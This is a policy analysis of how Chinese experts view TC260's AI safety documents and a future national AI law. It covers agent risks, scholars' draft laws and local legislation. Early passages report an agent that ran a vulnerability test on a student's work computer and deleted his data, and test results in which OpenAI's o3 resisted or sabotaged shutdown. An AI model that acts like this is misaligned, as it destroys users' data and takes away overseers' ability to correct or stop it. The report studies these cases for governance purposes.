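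Chinese experts disagree about what goes wrong in such cases. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, told CCTV News that the models had learned bad methods from human behaviour recorded online. He said they meant no harm, but nobody had taught them effectively that some ways of solving a problem are unacceptable. Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University put more weight on the controls around the model. He told Guangming Daily that models had become able to carry out long chains of actions, while isolation, permissions and testing had not kept up. He considered this the important issue, rather than whether AI had "suddenly lost control".

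Wei Tao, chief technology security officer at Ant Group, worries more about attackers. In Li Xinling (2026), *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, a China Youth Daily report on a computing conference, he described agents as clever but naive and very easy to mislead. Attackers can work through an agent's databases and tools, and instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to define exactly what an agent may do. The remedies overlap, but Zeng's account implies better training in values, Shao's implies stronger limits on access, and Wei's implies protection against manipulated inputs. TC260 lists both unexpected behaviour by models and the hijacking of agents' goals in version 3.0, so all three could find support there.

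One speaker at the conference offered four limits that are easier to apply than a general call for human control. An AI system may plan, improve itself, use resources and call on tools, but it may not rewrite its final goal, approve its own upgrades, acquire more resources or widen its own permissions. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, added that agents need traceable digital identities because they can't bear legal responsibility themselves and the people and organisations behind them must.

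Most of the cases in this commentary come from American companies, which probably makes them easier to discuss in Chinese state media. Tsinghua professor Xu Ke gave an exception, telling the conference that a student had asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability in an isolated environment. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data.

CAICT reports that OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, while Yao and colleagues report that it sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79%. The figures differ largely because the testers in CAICT's example had explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, while those in Yao and colleagues' example had not. The lower figure is in some ways more worrying, because in those cases the model disobeyed a direct instruction.

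### Too cautious or too weak?

Open complaints that the Framework is too cautious are hard to find. Zheng comes closest with his argument about the drawbacks of restricting AI, but he praises version 3.0 for leaving low-risk innovation room for trial and error. He objects instead to alarm, and wants policymakers to distinguish between what a model did in a test, guesses about whether it would do the same elsewhere, and the choice of a policy. In his view, a breakout in one test can't justify suspending all related research. He also finds it odd that American companies warn of danger while continuing to race, though he accepts that some of the danger is real.

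The law article *人工智能去风险原則下的分级治理* (2024) argues that China has the beginnings of an idea of graded governance but no concrete rules for it. But it also asks for sandboxes that exempt companies from some compliance duties. TC260 has since added risk grades, which partly address the lack of rules. It can't provide the exemptions, because a voluntary document can't release a company from a binding regulation.

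Technical experts have made a similar complaint more recently. Jia, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, call existing schemes for classifying and grading the risks of language models fragmented, and say that governance lags behind. The co-authors include Fang Binxing, a prominent figure often called the father of China's Great Firewall. They propose a standard "risk label card" for analysing real incidents and a scoring matrix that sorts risks into high, medium and low. Their method starts from incidents, whereas TC260's three criteria describe the system and its use. A regulator could sensibly use both, checking the grades against what happened in real incidents.

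Weng, the doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, wants firmer limits. His proposals include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup protections that still work when one part fails. He does not discuss the Framework by name, and neither the law article nor Jia and colleagues single it out in their summaries. But a designer who plans for an AI "Chernobyl" would not lower a safeguard merely because the latest assessment looked reassuring, so Weng's approach conflicts directly with Wen's on that point.

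## How do they connect the documents to a national AI law?

Chinese experts who discuss the planned AI law rarely mention TC260's documents by name. But they want the law to cover many of the same topics, such as security assessments, risk grades and human control over AI, and some use TC260's terms. China has no national AI law yet. Many experts expect a comprehensive one eventually, but they disagree about whether lawmakers should write it now or first see how narrower rules work.

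### Where the legislation stands

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in May 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum organised by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese statutes, published their legislative plans for the year, and the law was still in them. Legal Daily quotes both plans in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars.

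The State Council planned to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI, alongside narrower legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and supply chains. The Standing Committee was more reserved, asking the responsible bodies to research and draft legislation and saying it would schedule a review "depending on circumstances" (视情安排审议). AI legislation is therefore still in preparation, with no date for a first reading.

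The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning agency, has since sounded more urgent. Its spokesman Jiang Yi said on 31 July that work on the AI law would speed up, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and also promised safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin reported this in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

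Wang's statement is the closest an official has come to linking the law with the kind of document TC260 writes. Wang presented statutes and safety standards as parts of one programme but did not name TC260 or any of its documents.

The Standing Committee passed several laws on 6 November, but none on AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee also ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, which TC260 names in Framework 3.0 as a platform for international work on AI safety. Chinese bills usually go through three readings, and the committee meets about every two months, so an AI law before the spring of 2027 would be unusually quick.

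### Three drafts by scholars

Chinese academics have written full texts of a possible law while they wait. These drafts have no official status.

| Draft | Who wrote it | Date | Main regulatory idea | Which TC260 documents already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model law, version 1.0 | A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | August 2023 | Permits for activities on a "negative list" | Neither TC260-003 nor the Framework |
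| Scholars' draft | A group including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law | 16 March 2024 | Special supervision of "critical AI" | TC260-003, published the month before |
| Zhejiang University version 1.0 | Four research bodies, including the university's Guanghua Law School | 24 September 2026 | Matching a system's abilities to its task | All of them, including Framework 3.0 |

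The Academy's group wrote the text that DigiChina published as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) before TC260-003 and the Framework came out, so it could not have cited either. Zhang and Yang's group also wrote too early to cite the Framework.

Under the Academy's draft, a company would need a permit for any activity on the negative list but could do other AI work without one. The draft would also create a National AI Office to stop several agencies from regulating the same thing separately. In the DigiChina forum, Webster and colleagues (2023) point to the draft's requirements for human control and for social responsibility reports from foundation model developers. Human control later became a theme of the Framework, but the idea is too common in AI policy to suggest that TC260 took it from the Academy.

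The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), by Zhang, Yang and their colleagues, pays more attention to liability and copyright. In the introduction to its English translation, CSET says the draft specifies when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and lets companies train models on copyrighted material in most cases. The draft's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, highlights "critical AI" and the penalties for non-compliance.

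The copyright rule would directly affect TC260's work, because copyright infringement is one of the 31 risks that companies look for in their training data under TC260-003. If a national law made most training on copyrighted works lawful, some items that reviewers now mark as faulty could pass, even if the law didn't mention the standard and TC260 left its thresholds unchanged.

### The Zhejiang draft and TC260's criteria

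The Zhejiang draft has the closest visible resemblance to the Framework. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, explained it to Red Star News in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The team spent nearly six months on the text and cut it from 174 articles to 99. Its central principle is that risk comes from a poor match between three things:

- **Capability (能)** is what a system can do by itself, in four levels from assisting a person to acting autonomously.
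- **Cognitive maturity (智)** is how reliable and controllable it is for its intended use, also in four levels. Tests would cover matters such as accuracy, recognising abnormal inputs and whether a person can take over.
- **Task (事)** is what people ask it to do, in three levels of impact. The draft presumes a high impact where life, liberty, employment, public safety or similar interests are at stake.

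The hypothetical hospital agent that orders medicines without asking staff has the highest capability and a high-impact task, so it would need high cognitive maturity. If it often failed to notice an impossible dose, the hospital could limit it to suggesting orders, which would lower its capability, or move it to restocking bandages, which would lower the impact of its task. Sun prefers restricting or reassigning a weak system to scrapping it. Some uses would remain illegal however well a system performed.

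Sun said regulators should classify AI by setting, intelligence and scale of use, and then by features such as autonomy and the sensitivity of its data. The first three are TC260's grading criteria, in the same order. The team could have taken them from Framework 2.0, which TC260 had published a year earlier, but Sun did not mention the Framework in the interview.

The two schemes are less alike in how intelligence affects the grade. In TC260's scheme, a more intelligent system presumably carries more risk, other things being equal. The Zhejiang team separates the power to act, which demands more safeguards, from cognitive maturity, which makes a system suitable for harder tasks. This is an improvement, because a powerful agent that is unreliable should not get the same grade as one that is reliable.

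The draft would also require companies to assess a particular version of a system in a particular use, and to reassess it when either changes, which would help keep grades current after a model update. But Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the results would fit with existing liability rules. The levels allow 48 combinations, and without agreed tests two companies could grade the same system differently.

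### A unified law now or later?

In the journal forum *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), the editors wrote that support for speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream scholarly view, though scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and rules. The contributors included Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun from the 2024 drafting group, and Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

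Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at the same academy, favors a slower approach. He told Legal Daily that China should continue to make rules for individual fields and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. He thinks AI's uses differ too much for one statute, which could end up as a set of empty principles. Narrow rules can solve a specific problem quickly, and court cases and local experiments can show lawmakers what works.

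Zhi would wait to pass a national AI law until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how current regulation is working. He doesn't say how much they need to understand, and since AI changes every year, someone could always argue that it is too early. Zhi is more definite about the next three to five years, when he wants rules on the supply of data, clearer liability and a stronger legal basis for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments.

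The last proposal is the most relevant to TC260-003. The Interim Measures, which require the security assessment, are departmental rules and rank below statutes. Zhi wants to move such duties to a higher level of law "at an appropriate time", to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. Companies would then find it harder to challenge or ignore the duty to do an assessment, while the detailed tests could stay in TC260's national standard, where engineers can revise them more easily.

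In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), Hangzhou lawyer Zeng Lin explains that courts can use the Interim Measures when they reason about a provider's duty of care or industry standards, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding whether training a model infringes copyright. A recommended standard has even less legal force. If a statute settled the copyright question, judges could apply it instead of stretching a regulator's rules.

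Companies may be less keen on Zhi's proposal. Scholars told Caixin, in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), that the Zhejiang draft responds to complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many pre-launch procedures and heavy burdens on small firms. For a chatbot, the obvious examples of such procedures are filing and security assessment, and writing them into a statute without simplifying them would make the burden harder to remove. Zhi says the law should give prominence to innovation, so he would need to explain which checks to strengthen and which to drop.

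Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, wants the law to focus on a two-layer framework. In one layer, lawmakers would identify the social values and interests that everyone in the AI industry must take into account. In the other, they would decide who may make each kind of decision and what procedure they must follow. Dai also wants clear compliance routes for data, models and applications.

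This approach leaves room for TC260, though Dai did not mention the committee. Lawmakers could decide which agency may require a test and how a company can object, then leave the number of test samples to a standard. Such a law would require less technical knowledge than one that defined every risk grade, so passing it soon is easier to defend.

Other scholars reject the choice between one big law and many small ones. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told Procuratorate Daily that China should mainly amend and interpret existing branches of law, revising the rules repeatedly as it finds problems. Liu Yanhong of the China University of Political Science and Law thinks a unified law would not suit AI's rapid development, but that scattered laws can't control its risks systematically. She favours a "coordinated" model that is both flexible and systematic. Li Shiliang, a lawyer and deputy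 to the National People's Congress, thinks a comprehensive law is necessary in the long run and recommends working steadily towards it.

*人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) recommends a law whose structure could accommodate several of these views. The law would set out general provisions followed by rules for particular matters, and regulation would adjust to how people use a system. Xu and Zhang also want a clear safety bottom line, partly to prevent "over-securitisation" (泛安全化), in which officials hold back industry by treating too many issues as matters of *anquan*.

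Zhi's case for waiting is strongest for rules that depend on measuring risk, because China lacks many of the tests those rules would need. It is weaker for liability rules. A patient harmed by an AI system needs to know whether to sue the developer, the hospital or both, and lawmakers can decide that without an agreed way to measure intelligence.

### Local rules as a trial run

Cities and provinces are already writing their own AI laws. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. In *AI立法地方探路* (2026), the magazine Outlook Weekly describes a second round. By October 2026, drafts in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first reading, Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading, and Hangzhou and Guangdong had asked for public comments.

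The new drafts still have "promotion" or "development" in their titles, but they contain more on safety. They gather existing requirements such as security assessments, algorithm filing and content labels. Some go further than national rules. In fields such as medicine and finance, Jiangsu's draft would require a provider to explain an algorithm's decision to people whose rights it might affect. Hangzhou's drafters want to stop employers from using AI as an excuse for malicious layoffs.

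Wen Yuheng, who in a television appearance called the Framework a yardstick, told Outlook Weekly that similarities between local drafts reflect an emerging consensus and could inform national safety legislation. Zhang Linghan, who heads the institute where Wen works, also described local lawmakers as exploring approaches for national lawmakers. She and Wen can therefore support local trials without giving up on a comprehensive law.

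Most of these trials have barely started. A draft can show that officials in several cities like the same wording, but not that the wording prevents harm. Shenzhen's older law has produced better evidence. The city's legislature inspected how the law was working and found that officials sometimes paid more attention to announcing possible uses of AI than to getting people to use it. It recommended improvements, which the city adopted. That evidence was about industrial policy, and national lawmakers would need similar evidence about safety rules.

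Local governments can't settle everything, so the people the magazine interviewed also wanted national rules on liability, citizens' rights, regulation across regions and international affairs. They asked lawmakers to state that AI has no legal personality, and to divide responsibility among those who provide a system, those who deploy it and those who use it. Otherwise, a company that sells one chatbot throughout China would face different rules in different cities.

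### Who actually makes the connection?

Zhi, Dai and Sun do not cite the Framework or TC260-003 in their interviews, and neither do the experts in Procuratorate Daily. A direct citation would be the clearest evidence that a Chinese expert sees either document as a basis for the AI law. These experts refer instead to statutes, departmental rules and, in Zhi's case, the Global AI Governance Initiative. Zhi's call to strengthen security assessments is a practical connection, since TC260 wrote the tests, but he does not discuss how good the tests are. Legal scholars may have little reason to cite technical documents when they discuss what a statute should contain.

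Shared vocabulary is more common and harder to interpret. Xu and Zhang called for a "dynamic balance" between development and *anquan* in 2024, nearly two years before Wen used the phrase to explain Framework 3.0. Jiang Yi also used it at the NDRC's July briefing, where, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), Jiang called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Six weeks later, TC260 published Framework 3.0, which lists the same three in the same order in its principle on loss of control. Jiang and TC260 probably both drew on stock official phrases, since Jiang was evidently not quoting version 3.0.

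The Zhejiang team's criteria for classifying AI are better evidence of a link, because sharing three specific criteria in the same order is less likely to be a coincidence than sharing a slogan. But the criteria may have reached the team indirectly. Dong Yulan, a Hangzhou official who works on AI development, told Outlook Weekly that regulators should consider an application's setting, its level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment. The team was doing research for two of Hangzhou's local laws while it wrote its draft, so it may have picked up ideas from the city's officials, or the officials may have picked them up from the team.

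TC260's own principle on loss of control calls for laws and regulations, as well as the three systems that Jiang mentioned. It does not specify a comprehensive AI law, so amendments to existing statutes would also satisfy it.

Analysts writing in English draw the connection more explicitly. Geopolitechs sees Framework 1.0 as valuable mainly because it lays the groundwork for more detailed rules. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats laws, technical standards and proposals such as the Academy's model law as parts of one system. It describes how local experiments developed into national standards in two industries, self-driving cars and finance AI. This supports the idea that China tests rules before applying them more widely. But a national standard is easier to issue than a statute, and success in two industries doesn't show that the Framework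 will become part of an AI law.

### Do the scholars influence policy?

The history of the AI law supports Geopolitechs' view that academic debate has had little influence on policy. Scholars published a complete draft in August 2023 and another in March 2024, when most of the field seemed to want faster legislation. In May 2026 the Standing Committee still had no date for reviewing a bill.

The Zhejiang draft is some evidence to the contrary. Sun's team discussed its work with ministries, visited more than 20 companies and took part in research for Hangzhou's two local laws, so officials had a chance to hear its ideas before publication. But these discussions don't prove that any official changed their mind, and the team has an obvious reason to mention its official contacts.

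Academics may have more influence over standards than over statutes, since Hong Yanqing and others helped draft TC260-003. Scholars can also affect the law's content without affecting its timing. A government bill that included the Academy's negative list or the Zhejiang team's matching principle would be much stronger evidence of influence than the number of drafts or seminars, particularly if the drafting notes credited the scholars.
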